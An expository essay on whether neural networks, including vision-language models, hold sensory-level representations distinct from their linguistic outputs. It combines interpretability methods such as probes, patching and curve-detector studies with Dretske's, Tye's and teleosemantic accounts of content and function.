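# Whether Neural Networks Have Sensory-Level Representations Distinct from Their Linguistic Outputs

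## What a sensory-level representation would be

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections between the layers. The lists of numbers that the network computes along the way are called activations, and they often contain more information about the input than the output does. Philosophers of perception similarly distinguish, in people and animals, between seeing the exact shade of a wall and saying, or even thinking, what shade it is. A sensory-level representation in a network, if networks have any, would be an internal state with content about a stimulus or its source, which the network can have without putting that content into words or concepts.

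A vision-language model, which receives images and text and answers in text, is shown a picture of an ostrich edited to have three legs. Asked how many legs the animal has, it answers "2". *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), which introduced pictures of this kind, reports that five models of that year counted the legs of altered animals correctly about 2 per cent of the time. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined the internal activations of three such models, two of different sizes from the Qwen family and one called LLaVA. They trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, to read a count from one to nine at every layer. When the model gave the familiar, wrong count, the probe put more than half of its probability on the true count in at least one intermediate layer in 49.8 per cent of cases for the smaller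 Qwen model and 62.5 per cent for the larger. The test is lenient, because a single layer is enough to pass it. But Zhou and colleagues included only layers where the probe was over 90 per cent accurate on held-out pictures, and they had trained the probes on ordinary photographs of things to count, which included no altered ostriches.

A simple probe can read "three" from the middle of a network that answers "two". The state it reads might be something like a percept that never reaches the answer. It might equally be a draft of the verbal answer, since Zhou and colleagues read the activations at the same position the answer comes from. Or it might not be a representation at all, only a pattern that correlates with pictures of three legs, which the probe uses but the network does not.

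Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, and the content is how that state represents things as being. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for vehicles, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, and for properties of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. In the larger Qwen model, the vehicle would be some aspect of a list of 3,584 numbers at one layer. Its content could be that the animal has three legs, that the image contains three thin upright shapes, or that the next word should be "3". All three are true of the same pictures, so a probe's success on those pictures doesn't show which of them the model represents.

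Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, note that machine-learning researchers call any useful internal encoding a representation, whereas philosophers usually require more than a state that tracks some feature of the world. Williams and colleagues define a representation as a component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. Under that definition, the ostrich state is a representation only if its function is to carry information about the number of legs.

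### From pixels to words

A colour photograph reaches a network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the intensity of red, green and blue. A convolutional network slides small filters over this grid. At each place, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds the products. A filter for vertical edges gives a large sum where light meets dark along an upright line. A rectification step then sets every sum below a threshold to zero, and a pooling step merges the responses from neighbouring places, which makes the result less sensitive to small shifts. The next layer applies new filters to the output of the last. Buckner argues in *Empiricism without Magic* that the layers together remove "nuisance variation", the differences of size, position and angle that make two views of one chair look less alike than a chair and a table. He borrows an image from neuroscience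 in which the categories start out tangled like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, and the layers unfold them until a flat cut can separate them. In a network that classifies images, the last layer gives a score for each label on a fixed list, and no part of the network contains sentences.

Language models have a different design, the transformer. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Every layer then updates the vector at each position in two steps, which Zhou and colleagues write for the Qwen models as

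$$y = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad z = y + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(y)).$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $z$ is its output, and Norm rescales the numbers. The attention step gives each position a weighted mixture of information from itself and earlier positions. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Because both steps add their results to the existing vector, the vector at each position is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream.

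Words come out at one place. After the last layer, the model takes the vector $h$ at the final position and multiplies it with a stored vector $W[t]$ for each token $t$ in its vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{logit}(t) = \mathrm{Norm}(h)\cdot W[t].$$

Tokens with higher logits are more probable. The model picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one.

A vision-language model puts a vision encoder in front of a language model. The encoder, often itself a transformer, cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A connecting module then converts these vectors to the width the language model uses. The resulting visual tokens come before the question in the input sequence, and the language model processes them as if they were words. One model in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues received 2,928 visual tokens for a single picture. Encoders in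 open models process each image separately. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, confirmed for one Qwen model that disturbing the first of two images leaves the encoder's output for the second unchanged, so any comparison between the images must happen inside the language model.

In this layout, the vectors at the visual token positions affect the answer only if later positions retrieve information from them through attention, because the model does not turn those vectors into words. A model can therefore hold information about the picture that is not directly connected to its output.

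### What the tools can and cannot show

The commonest tool is the linear probe. For an activation vector $h$ it computes

$$\hat p = \sigma(w^{\top}h + c),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training fits only the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ while the network itself stays fixed. A good probe experiment closes off shortcuts. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on building sites, the researchers worked with 355 pairs of images and kept both members of a pair on the same side of the split between training and testing, so that the probe could not succeed by recognising a scene. Even then, as they stress, accuracy shows that the information is linearly available and not that the model uses it.

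A probe can also succeed by picking up something other than the representation it is meant to test. Zhang gave models two images and asked which shape in the second matched a marked shape in the first. A readout that compared the models' states at the marked shape and at its candidates was right almost every time. But the matching shapes were identical pixel for pixel, and the readout was already close to its maximum accuracy at the output of the vision encoder, so it was measuring the input. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed models a blue banana, which the models sometimes called "yellow". Linear probes detected the altered colour about equally well whether the answer was right or wrong. They concede that probes trained on specific colour labels would be a more targeted test of whether the state encodes the colour itself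 or something correlated with it.

A failed probe also does not prove that the information is absent. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) lists five visual concepts on which a model answered at least 93 per cent of questions correctly, while no probe on its averaged visual tokens exceeded 67 per cent. Three of the five concern a part of a person, such as the hair, which covers only a few image patches. Averaging over many tokens may have diluted the information the model uses from those patches.

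Similarity analysis tests, without labels, whether two networks or two layers represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. If $K_f(x_i, x_j)$ is the similarity of inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ in the activations of network $f$, and $K_g(x_i, x_j)$ is their similarity in network $g$, the two networks are aligned to the extent that these values agree across all pairs. The method is attractive for questions about map-like structure because it compares whole geometries. Landau and Keren object that it cannot establish content, because two systems may arrange their states similarly even when nothing determines what any one state represents or when it would be in error. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models can show more agreement by chance and that many reported alignments disappeared after correcting for this.

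In feature visualisation, researchers look for the input that most strongly activates a chosen unit, either by searching a collection of images or by adjusting an artificial image step by step until the unit's activation peaks. Early work of this kind on image classifiers suggested that single units respond to red or to vertical edges. The resulting image is a hypothesis about what the unit represents. It shows what activates the unit most, but it shows little of what activates it weakly and doesn't show how later layers use those activations.

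In larger models single units rarely line up with one recognisable property. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover such properties from mixtures of units. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a longer list $z$ in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \quad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}, \quad \text{loss} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

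ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first part of the loss penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises long lists of active entries, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each entry of $z$ is a candidate vehicle. The reconstruction always loses some information. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced the original activations with modified reconstructions, accuracy dropped by 2 to 5 per cent in pilot runs. The number and fineness of the features also depend on the experimenter's settings, so one feature may split into several in a larger autoencoder. Many researchers regard this as a defect to repair, but Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single true decomposition to find. If they are right, whether there is a feature for three legs depends on the purpose of the decomposition.

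The logit lens applies the model's own output step to an intermediate layer. It multiplies that layer's vector with the vocabulary vectors to find the word the model would produce if it stopped there. Small choices in method strongly affect the result. For one model, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found the colour word at an average rank of 170 when they looked for a single spelling, and at 2.8 when they accepted six written forms. The lens is also biased for the present question because it detects only what already lies along the directions of words, so a state in some other format will look like noise.

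All these methods only observe a state, so researchers have to interfere with it to learn whether it has any effect. Ablation removes or blocks a component. Zhang blocked the attention from the second image to the first in 32 heads of a Qwen model, and accuracy on the shape-matching task fell by 15.2 percentage points. Blocking random sets of heads from the same layers nearly always produced a smaller drop. Patching replaces a state with the corresponding state from another run. Zhou and colleagues ran the smaller Qwen model on a normal ostrich, swapped in the final-position vector from the run on the three-legged one, and measured how far the answer moved towards "3". It hardly moved when they swapped vectors in the middle layers, where the true count was often readable, but moved noticeably when they did so at layer 27 of 36 or later.

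The middle state may still affect the answer. The swap changed only one position, so later layers could still draw on the visual tokens of the normal bird. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues instead replaced the vectors at every position of a layer, which changed 60 to 84 per cent of answers from the colour in the picture to the expected one, compared with 0 to 1 per cent when they replaced only the last position. But the layers above depend only on those vectors, so replacing them all amounts to showing the model the other picture, and a high rate should be expected at any depth. Their comparison of token types is more informative. Replacing only the visual tokens produced most of the full effect in every model, while replacing only the text tokens produced almost none.

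Interventions can also mislead by forcing a network into states it never enters by itself, or by activating pathways that are normally inactive. To guard against this, Zhang makes random edits of equal size and checks that the altered vectors keep a normal length. Null results can be inconclusive too. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) reports that models encode answers in their middle layers that they do not give. Patching whole layers there did not bring those answers out, but its authors acknowledge that a finer-grained method could reopen the question of whether the encoded answers affect the output.

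### Where the conditions come from

None of these tools provides a criterion for calling a state sensory. Such a criterion has to come from the philosophy of perception, particularly two books published in 1995.

In *Naturalizing the Mind*, Fred Dretske identified experiences with states that have the natural function of indicating how things are. According to *Dretske on naturalizing the mind*, a state that has the function of indicating darkness has the content that it is dark, and it keeps that content even when something triggers it at noon. "Natural" excludes functions that somebody assigned, such as a fuel gauge's function of indicating the level of petrol. Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind* describes Dretske's further distinction between systemic functions, which a creature inherits from the evolution of its species, and acquired functions, which it gains by learning. Experience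 is non-conceptual and depends on systemic functions, while thought is conceptual and depends on acquired ones. A trained network fits this scheme badly because training produces both its edge filters and its grasp of what ostriches usually look like. Anyone who applies Dretske's account to networks has to decide whether training resembles evolution or learning.

Michael Tye, in *Ten Problems of Consciousness*, held that the felt character of an experience consists in content that is poised, abstract and non-conceptual. Content is poised when it is positioned to affect what the subject believes and wants. It is abstract when it includes no particular object, so two tomatoes that look exactly alike give the same content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content*, a state can represent the world non-conceptually if the subject need not have the concepts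 required to specify what it represents. Tye also proposed that visual experiences use arrays whose cells correspond to directions in the field of view and hold symbols for such things as colour, distance and the slant of a surface. The arrangement of the cells is itself part of the representation, as it is on a map.

Dretske and Tye both offered theories of conscious experience. Dretske claimed to account for "the qualitative, the first-person, aspect of our sensory and affective life" (quoted in McIntyre 1999, *Naturalizing Phenomenology*). He identified the qualities of an experience with the properties that the senses represent objects as having, as Metapsychology's *Naturalizing the Mind* explains. Meeting one of their conditions would not show that a network is conscious, because theorists also ascribe non-conceptual content to early stages of visual processing that people do not experience.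 Dretske further required that experiences feed the formation of thoughts, and Tye's requirement that content be poised plays a similar role. A philosopher who denies that experience consists in representation will not accept even the full set as enough. The conditions are still useful as conditions on representation, and each can become a test.

The mildest of them requires that a state indicate that something is the case, and that the state can also occur when that is false. Suppose bad lighting caused the "three" state in response to an ordinary ostrich. The state has content if it then misrepresents the bird as having three legs. If it merely indicates "three legs, or two legs in bad light", it is a correlate and can never be wrong.

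The natural function criterion concerns where a state's function comes from. A researcher can fit a probe to an activation and read information from it, much as a forester reads a tree's age from its rings, but this is not evidence that the activation is there to carry that information. Such evidence has to come from the network's training or from how its later layers depend on the activation.

In a map-like representation, relations among the parts must stand for relations among the things represented. Visual tokens have some of this structure from the start because each begins as one patch of the image, but the network's designers built that in. A stricter test is whether distances and directions in the activations match those in the scene, and whether the network's behaviour depends on that match.

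A state is independent of concepts if the network could be in it without having the concepts we would use to describe it. Testing for this requires an account of what it is for a network to have a concept, which is harder to give for a network than for a person who can explain what she means.

The requirement that the state be independent of verbal output comes less from Dretske and Tye than from how language models are built. The state must be present and affect processing whichever words the model produces, and it must be more than an early version of those words. The "three" state that Zhou and colleagues found is a doubtful candidate because it occurs at the position that produces the answer, and states at the visual tokens are better candidates.

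## Indicators and the possibility of error

A state indicates a condition when its occurrence carries information that the condition holds, as smoke indicates fire. Dretske gave this idea a strict definition in 1981, and Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, begin from it when they ask whether language models represent anything. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if and only if

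$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1,$$

where $k$ is background knowledge about the source. A doorbell carries the information that somebody is at the door if, given its wiring, nothing else could make it ring. If damp sets it off one time in a thousand, it does not carry that information, even on the occasions when a visitor really is pressing the button.

Few states of a trained network would pass such a test. Other theorists therefore require only that the signal raise the probability that $s$ is $F$, or they measure how far it reduces uncertainty. The usual measure is mutual information,

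$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X)$, the entropy, is the average uncertainty about $X$ in bits, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $Y$.

Indication alone is not representation, because a representation can be wrong. On the strict definition, a state carries the information that a curve is present only when a curve is present, so it can never be wrong. Dretske allowed for error by tying what a state represents to what it indicated at the end of a period of learning. After that period, the state could occur without the condition and be false. The weaker definitions allow the state to occur without the curve, but they do not make its occurrence a mistake, just as smoke from a stage machine is not an error about fire.

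Jerry Fodor called a closely related difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose a state occurs whenever a dog is in view, and also when a fox crosses the field at dusk. We want to say that the state means "dog" and that the fox triggers it by mistake. But the state correlates most reliably with "dog, or fox at dusk", and if that is its content, the fox causes no error. Landau and Keren argue that covariance cannot determine which content the state has, because both fit the same record of occurrences.

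A small calculation shows how much this matters. Imagine a unit in an image classifier that fires on 90 per cent of curves and 10 per cent of shadows, in a world where every input is one or the other. If $b$ is the share of curves among the inputs, then

$$P(\text{curve} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{0.9\,b}{0.9\,b + 0.1\,(1-b)}.$$

| Per 1,000 inputs | Curves common | Curves rare |
|---|---|---|
| Curves | 500 | 50 |
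| Shadows | 500 | 950 |
| Firings on curves | 450 | 45 |
| Firings on shadows | 50 | 95 |
| Probability of a curve, given firing | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Mutual information | 0.53 bits | 0.12 bits |

Firing raises the probability of a curve from 0.5 to 0.9 in one setting and from 0.05 to 0.32 in the other, so by the probability-raising definition the unit indicates curves in both. Yet where curves are rare, about two in three firings are responses to shadows. By Dretske's definition, which requires a probability of 1, the unit indicates neither curves nor shadows. Only "curve or shadow" meets that requirement, and it is true of every input, whether or not the unit fires. Mutual information does not favour curves either. Since every input that isn't a curve is a shadow, the unit carries exactly as many bits about shadows as about curves.

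The 50 or 95 shadow firings are errors only if the unit's job is to indicate curves, and the table doesn't show whether it is. Suppose the unit has its present weights because firing on curves helped the network tell wheels from fences. Then firing on a shadow is a failure to do its job, even where curves are rare and these failures outnumber successes. But if the unit has those weights because firing on both curves and shadows helped, since both mark the outlines of objects, the same table contains no false firings. Whether training can give a unit a job in this sense is a further question.

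### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, devised an experimental test for each of three such requirements that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse. Her examples are language models, but the set-up fits any network. It divides the network at some layer. The part below the division turns an input $s$ into an activation vector $h(s)$, and the part above turns $h(s)$ into an output. The network performs a task that has a measure of how good each output is.

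Her information condition requires the activations $h$ to carry information about a property $Z$ of the inputs. To test this, an experimenter trains a probe on some inputs and tries it on others. The probe's average loss cannot fall below $H(Z \mid h)$, the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains once the activations are known, so a low loss on new inputs guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information between $Z$ and the activations.

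The use condition says that the network must use this information to perform the task. Here the experimenter edits the vector with a function $a$ that makes every plausible probe $g_Z$ for the property less certain, while probes $g_Y$ for all other properties go on giving nearly the same predictions:

$$H\big(g_Z(a(h(s)))\big) > H\big(g_Z(h(s))\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g_Y(h(s)) \,\|\, g_Y(a(h(s)))\big) \approx 0.$$

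$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of predictions departs from another. If the network uses the information, removing it should make the output worse in a way that fits the property. For example, after "the man with the children", a network might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If an edit that removes information about singular and plural moves both to 50 per cent, that is evidence that the network uses this information. A change to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were" would not be evidence, even if it made the score much worse, because the network would still favour the singular.

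To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter instead picks an input on which the network fails, pushes the probes' predictions towards the true value of $Z$ without changing anything else, and checks whether the output improves. Harding imagines a language model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that some state in the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, correcting that state to "noun" should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

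This gives an answer to the disjunction problem. Suppose a shadow activates the curve unit, the network mislabels the picture, and turning the unit down corrects the label. The activation was then an error, because if the unit had meant "curve or shadow", there would have been nothing to correct. But the standard of correctness comes from the task, which Harding stipulates, and she says openly that her notion of representation is relative to it. Not all theorists would count the shadow case as an error, either. Harding mentions a strict branch of teleosemantics, associated with Karen Neander, whose adherents usually deny that a state misrepresents when the system is working normally and only the environment is unfavorable.

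No experiment meets these conditions exactly, because nobody can train every plausible probe or control for every other property. Harding therefore recommends training several probes and comparing each edit with random edits of the same size. Iterative null-space projection, a popular method, repeatedly deletes the directions a linear probe relies on. A non-linear probe can still recover the property afterwards, and the deletion can damage other properties whose directions overlap with the deleted ones. Swapping in a state from another input has a different weakness, because the experimenter must assume that the state represents its own input correctly. Zhou and colleagues relied on this assumption when they moved a vector from the three-legged ostrich to the normal one, but they also needed to find out whether the vector represented the three-legged ostrich correctly.

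The ostrich example also shows why the conditions must be kept separate. In the relevant cases, the probe decodes "three" from a picture of three legs, so the state meets the information condition but contains no error to correct. If the state is a representation, it is accurate, and the error arises from how later layers use it.

### Yetman's account of language models

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers conditions for representation that are not tied to a single task. An internal state $R$ of a system represents a feature $z$ if $R$ carries information about $z$, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to $z$, and $R$ plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances. Yetman presents the conditions as jointly sufficient but does not claim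 that each is necessary.

Someone who can only use a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk does not exploit its information about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink at the printing works, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing its owner does is related to the ink.

For language models, the rival explanation is that they contain something like an enormous look-up table pairing inputs with stored outputs. Yetman's main evidence against this is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. When they retrained it on games with a quarter of the possible lines of play removed, it still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time in ordinary games. A look-up table would have had no entries for many of the move sequences in those games. Yetman treats such results as strongly suggestive but not as proof,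 because they concern behaviour and only an intervention can show which internal state is responsible.

Yetman leaves out misrepresentation. Harding, following Nicholas Shea, wants misrepresentation to explain a system's failures, and Yetman replies that it cannot do so alone. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost, while one whose map is right only about the highways will do well as long as she stays on them. This is a fair point about explanation, but the possibility of error also serves to distinguish a representation of "dog" from one of "dog, or fox at dusk", and the four conditions do not obviously draw that distinction without it. A unit that met them for curves would probably also meet them for "curve or curved shadow", because the network's behaviour would be just as robustly related to both.

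Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), also find Harding's condition redundant for their purposes. This is easier to accept for belief, their subject, than for a unit in a vision network. If a state marks sentences as true, marking a false sentence as true is an error on any reading, but a unit in a vision network has no such ready-made standard.

### Why an accurate probe can mislead

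A probe's accuracy can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. In the example of the imaginary curve unit, a probe that reads the unit is right 90 per cent of the time when curves and shadows are equally common. But when curves are rare, a probe can ignore the unit, always answer "shadow", and be right 95 per cent of the time.

A subtler problem is the capacity of the probe. Activations preserve most of the information in the input, so a sufficiently powerful probe can work out a property that the network itself never computed. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how this could happen with Othello-GPT. Probes on its activations recovered the contents of each square of the board with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. But a powerful enough probe might learn the rules of the game in its own training, then extract the list of moves from the activations and calculate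 the board from them, even if the model did not represent the board.

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, as Harding describes them, help check whether a probe succeeds by memorising labels. The experimenter keeps the activations but gives each kind of input an arbitrary label. In a study of parts of speech, "dog" might be labelled a verb throughout and "run" a preposition. Because these labels follow no pattern, a probe can only succeed by memorising them. If a probe of a given size does nearly as well on these labels as on the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network. Harding reads the method as a way to narrow down which probes could plausibly stand in for the network's own later layers, which presumably do not decode information by memorising it.

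*Conditional probing* (2021) defines a probing result relative to a chosen family of probes and measures what a layer adds beyond a baseline. A baseline taken at the vision encoder would have exposed the problem with Zhang's shape-matching readout.

Even a well-chosen probe does not test Harding's use condition. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore separates the claim that a network forms a linearly decodable feature from the claim that the rest of the network uses it.

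### Curve detectors

The best-studied candidates for a sensory feature in an artificial network are the curve detectors of InceptionV1, an older convolutional network that classifies photographs. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues, 2020) describes these units, which appeared in four successive early layers even though the network was trained only to assign labels such as breeds of dog. The study focuses on ten of them in layer 3b, especially unit 379.

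This unit fires in 11 per cent of cases across the dataset, mostly weakly. Every variation of feature visualisation the researchers tried produced pictures of curves. Such pictures show only what activates a unit most, so Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images with no curve. The unit fired strongly almost only for curves. But strong firing is so rare that the unit fired weakly or not at all for most of the images he classed as curves, which the researchers attributed partly to labelling errors.

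They therefore weighted each level of firing by how much it contributes to the unit's average output. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves make up 55 per cent. They suggest that the rest are labelling errors or cases where noise makes the unit "misfire". They had some evidence of labelling errors, because when they traced which parts of an image had driven the unit, many images labelled as having no curves turned out to contain faint ones that Cammarata had missed. But the distribution of firings provides no standard by which some of them are wrong, so calling them misfires assumes that the unit has the job of detecting curves.

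Photographs do not come with labels for orientation and radius, so the researchers also drew their own stimuli, as neuroscientists do. They varied the orientation and curvature of a drawn arc and recorded each unit's response. The result is a tuning curve, a graph that peaks at the orientation the unit responds to most. As the arc turns, one unit stops responding and the next starts, and together the units cover nearly the whole circle. They respond across a wide range of radii and largely regardless of colour and brightness. They also respond weakly to straight edges and to angles. This could count as a small error, though the weak response to edges may be what a graded measure of curvature should give, since a straight edge is the limiting case of a curve with an infinite radius.

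*Curve Circuits* (2021), a follow-up by largely the same group, traces these responses to an algorithm in the network's weights that assembles curves from lines and edges. The researchers then set the weights of a small network by hand to carry out the same algorithm, and its units responded to drawn curves much as those in the original network do. This is strong evidence about how the original units come to fire, and it makes a chance correlation with curves very unlikely.

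*Curve Detectors* provides excellent evidence for Harding's information condition but less complete evidence for the use condition. Its experiments mostly test what activates the curve units. The next layer contains units for spirals and object boundaries, which could plausibly be built from curves, but the paper gives no figures for how the network's labels change when the curve units are removed. An ablation could test use by silencing these units and checking whether the network gets worse at recognizing clocks and cups but not textures without curves. To test for misrepresentation, one could find a photograph in which a shadow activates a curve unit and the network gives the wrong label, then check whether reducing the unit's activation corrects the label.

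Later work has extended the finding but made it less clear what carries the representation. The tuning curves in layer 3b left gaps at some orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network and found more curve features, which fill several of these gaps. These features are mixtures of neurons, so the search through single neurons had missed them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) repeated the tuning experiment on a vision transformer and found curve detectors in its second layer, each tuned to a particular angle and together covering all angles. A transformer has no sliding filters, so the result suggests that curve detection does not depend on the convolutional design. The study also found features that respond to a particular row, column or patch of the image, with more diffuse responses at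 deeper layers.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) gives reason for caution about optimising images to find out what part of a network represents. TRIBE v2 is a network that predicts how regions of the human brain respond to what a person sees. Images optimised to excite its version of a face region contained facial features, but they produced a stronger predicted response than the real faces in the test. The study likens them to adversarial super-stimuli rather than typical examples. For a region that responds to places, the optimised images were fields of parallel lines that do not obviously look like places.

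### A curve in the world, in the image or in the pixels

Even if the curve units represent something, their content could lie at several points on the path from the scene to the unit. It could be the curved rim of a bowl, the arc that the rim projects onto the photograph, or a certain pattern of pixel values. Determining which of these is the content is called the distality problem. Philosophers call content about the stimulus itself proximal and content about its source distal. Landau and Keren point out that the same problem arises for a brain state caused by dogs, since the light from the dog and the image on the retina also cause it.

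The units respond to curves regardless of colour and brightness, so they cannot be representing any single pattern of pixels. Someone could still propose that they represent a very long list of patterns joined by "or", which is another form of the disjunction problem. Two facts count against this proposal. The patterns have little in common except that they show curves, and the algorithm in the weights explains why these patterns and no others belong on the list. However, *Curve Detectors* reports some evidence for a description in terms of pixels, because barely perceptible changes to a drawn arc shifted a unit's response by several standard deviations. A pixel description would include those shifts, while they are noise if the unit represents curves.

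It is harder to tell whether the unit represents a curved edge in a scene or a curve in the image. The strongest responses that Cammarata and colleagues recorded, up to 24 standard deviations above the average, were to simple drawings. These responses are false if the unit represents an edge in a scene, because there is no scene, but correct if it represents a curve in the image. The units in layer 3b seem better described as representing curves in the image, since a bare arc is enough to activate them and their behavior can be explained without reference to solid objects.

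In the next layer, 4a, unit 406 looks at first like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responds to curves at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. If the unit is described as detecting patterns in the image, it has three unrelated preferences, whereas "a tilted circle in three dimensions" covers all three. Cammarata and colleagues prefer the three-dimensional description but say that this is a judgement call.

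Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that when researchers use examples to identify what a unit detects, every example fits many descriptions. Where we see an aeroplane, the network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and if all the examples are aeroplanes, researchers can't tell which description is right. Automated methods that choose the best match from a fixed list of concepts can also go wrong because the right concept may not be on the list. Räz recommends combining several methods and using synthetic data, in which an experimenter can separate properties that occur together in photographs. One could show unit 406 a flat drawing with the same outline as a tilted rim. One could also turn the cup and check whether the unit keeps responding to it as its outline changes, which is how psychologists test for perceptual constancy.

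Such pictures would show what the unit responds to. Landau and Keren argue that its content also depends on how later parts of the network use its output. If later layers used the curve units in 3b for cup rims, zebra stripes and strands of fur, a curve in the image would be the only content that fitted all these uses. If only units for cups and pans used unit 406's output, that would favour the view that it represents a rim.

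## Whether training gives a network's states natural functions

Whether a curve unit makes a mistake when it fires on a shadow depends on its function, which Harding's tests define by a task the experimenter picks. Many philosophers define function by history instead. On their account, an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its kind did that explains why it is there now. A trained network also has a history, in which many small corrections turned random weights into useful ones. Whether that history can give the network's states functions depends on what a function is.

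### What a heart is for

A heart reliably pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Larry Wright's analysis from the 1970s explains the difference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* presents it, the function of X is Z if and only if Z is a consequence of X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. We have hearts because they pump blood, not because they make a noise.

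The formula counts too many effects as functions. Suppose a man grips a live pole and the current keeps him from letting go. His grip conducts the current and persists because it does so, so the formula makes conducting electricity its function. The formula would also give a function to a small rock described in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018), which stays in place on a river bed by holding a larger rock in place above it. Later theorists narrowed the formula by specifying the process through which an effect must explain why something is there. According to *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency* (Jacob 2015), Ruth Millikan defines a trait's function as the effect that explains why the trait went on reproducing. Karen Neander's definition for physiology is narrower still. An organ's function is what organs of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness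 of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ.

On these selected-effects theories, a thing can have a function it cannot perform. A pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why we call the gland defective. Teleosemantics, the family of theories that ground content in functions, relies on this feature because it allows a state to have the function of indicating curves and still occur when there is no curve.

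Robert Cummins gave "function" a different sense in 1975, in which a component's function is its contribution to some capacity of the larger system, whatever the component's history. If we want to explain how blood circulates, the heart's function is to pump, and the noise it makes has no function. But making that noise does count as a function when we explain how a doctor can detect a leaking valve with a stethoscope, because the noise contributes to that ability.

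Interpretability experiments mostly establish functions in Cummins's sense, which are contributions to a system's capacities. The attention heads that Zhang blocked contribute to matching shapes, however they arose. But a function in this sense is relative to the capacity under study, and a network also has the capacity to mistake shadows for wheels. A unit that fires on shadows contributes to that capacity, and Cummins's account does not count the contribution as a failure.

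### Functions that nobody assigned

An eye's function is natural in Dretske's sense because it doesn't depend on what anyone wants, whereas a fuel gauge has an assigned function, which depends on what drivers want to know. Assigned functions can't explain where content comes from, because the wishes they depend on already have content, so the explanation would be circular.

He also distinguishes systemic functions, which come from evolution, from acquired ones, which come from learning. A speed gauge with a blank dial illustrates the distinction, although people assign both of its functions. The maker builds it so that the needle's position indicates how fast an axle turns. A buyer with large wheels writes "60" beside one position, and a buyer with small wheels writes "45" beside the same one. The position indicates the same axle speed in both cars, but its function is to indicate a different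 road speed in each. In an animal, evolution takes the maker's role and learning takes the buyer's. A dog's hearing has the function of indicating sounds, and experience may give one of those sounds the further function of indicating dinner.

Most networks start from random weights, so if only evolution can confer systemic functions, they have none. One could instead distinguish systemic from acquired functions by which came first in training. The builders of many vision-language models train a vision encoder first and then connect it to a language model. The encoder's responses to edges would then count as systemic because they precede the later training, which gives them further uses. This preserves part of Dretske's scheme, but he tied systemic functions to the history of a species, and an encoder does not belong to a species.

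### The argument from training

The case for functions in networks is short:

1. If a process keeps something because of an effect that it or things of its kind have had, then producing that effect is its function.
2. Training keeps a network's weights because of their effect on the loss, the number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones.
3. So trained states have functions.

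The premises are about weights, but the conclusion is about states, such as the firing of a curve unit. A firing lasts for only one input, so training cannot preserve it. Training can preserve a disposition to fire on curves, and each firing then has a function in the way a single heartbeat does.

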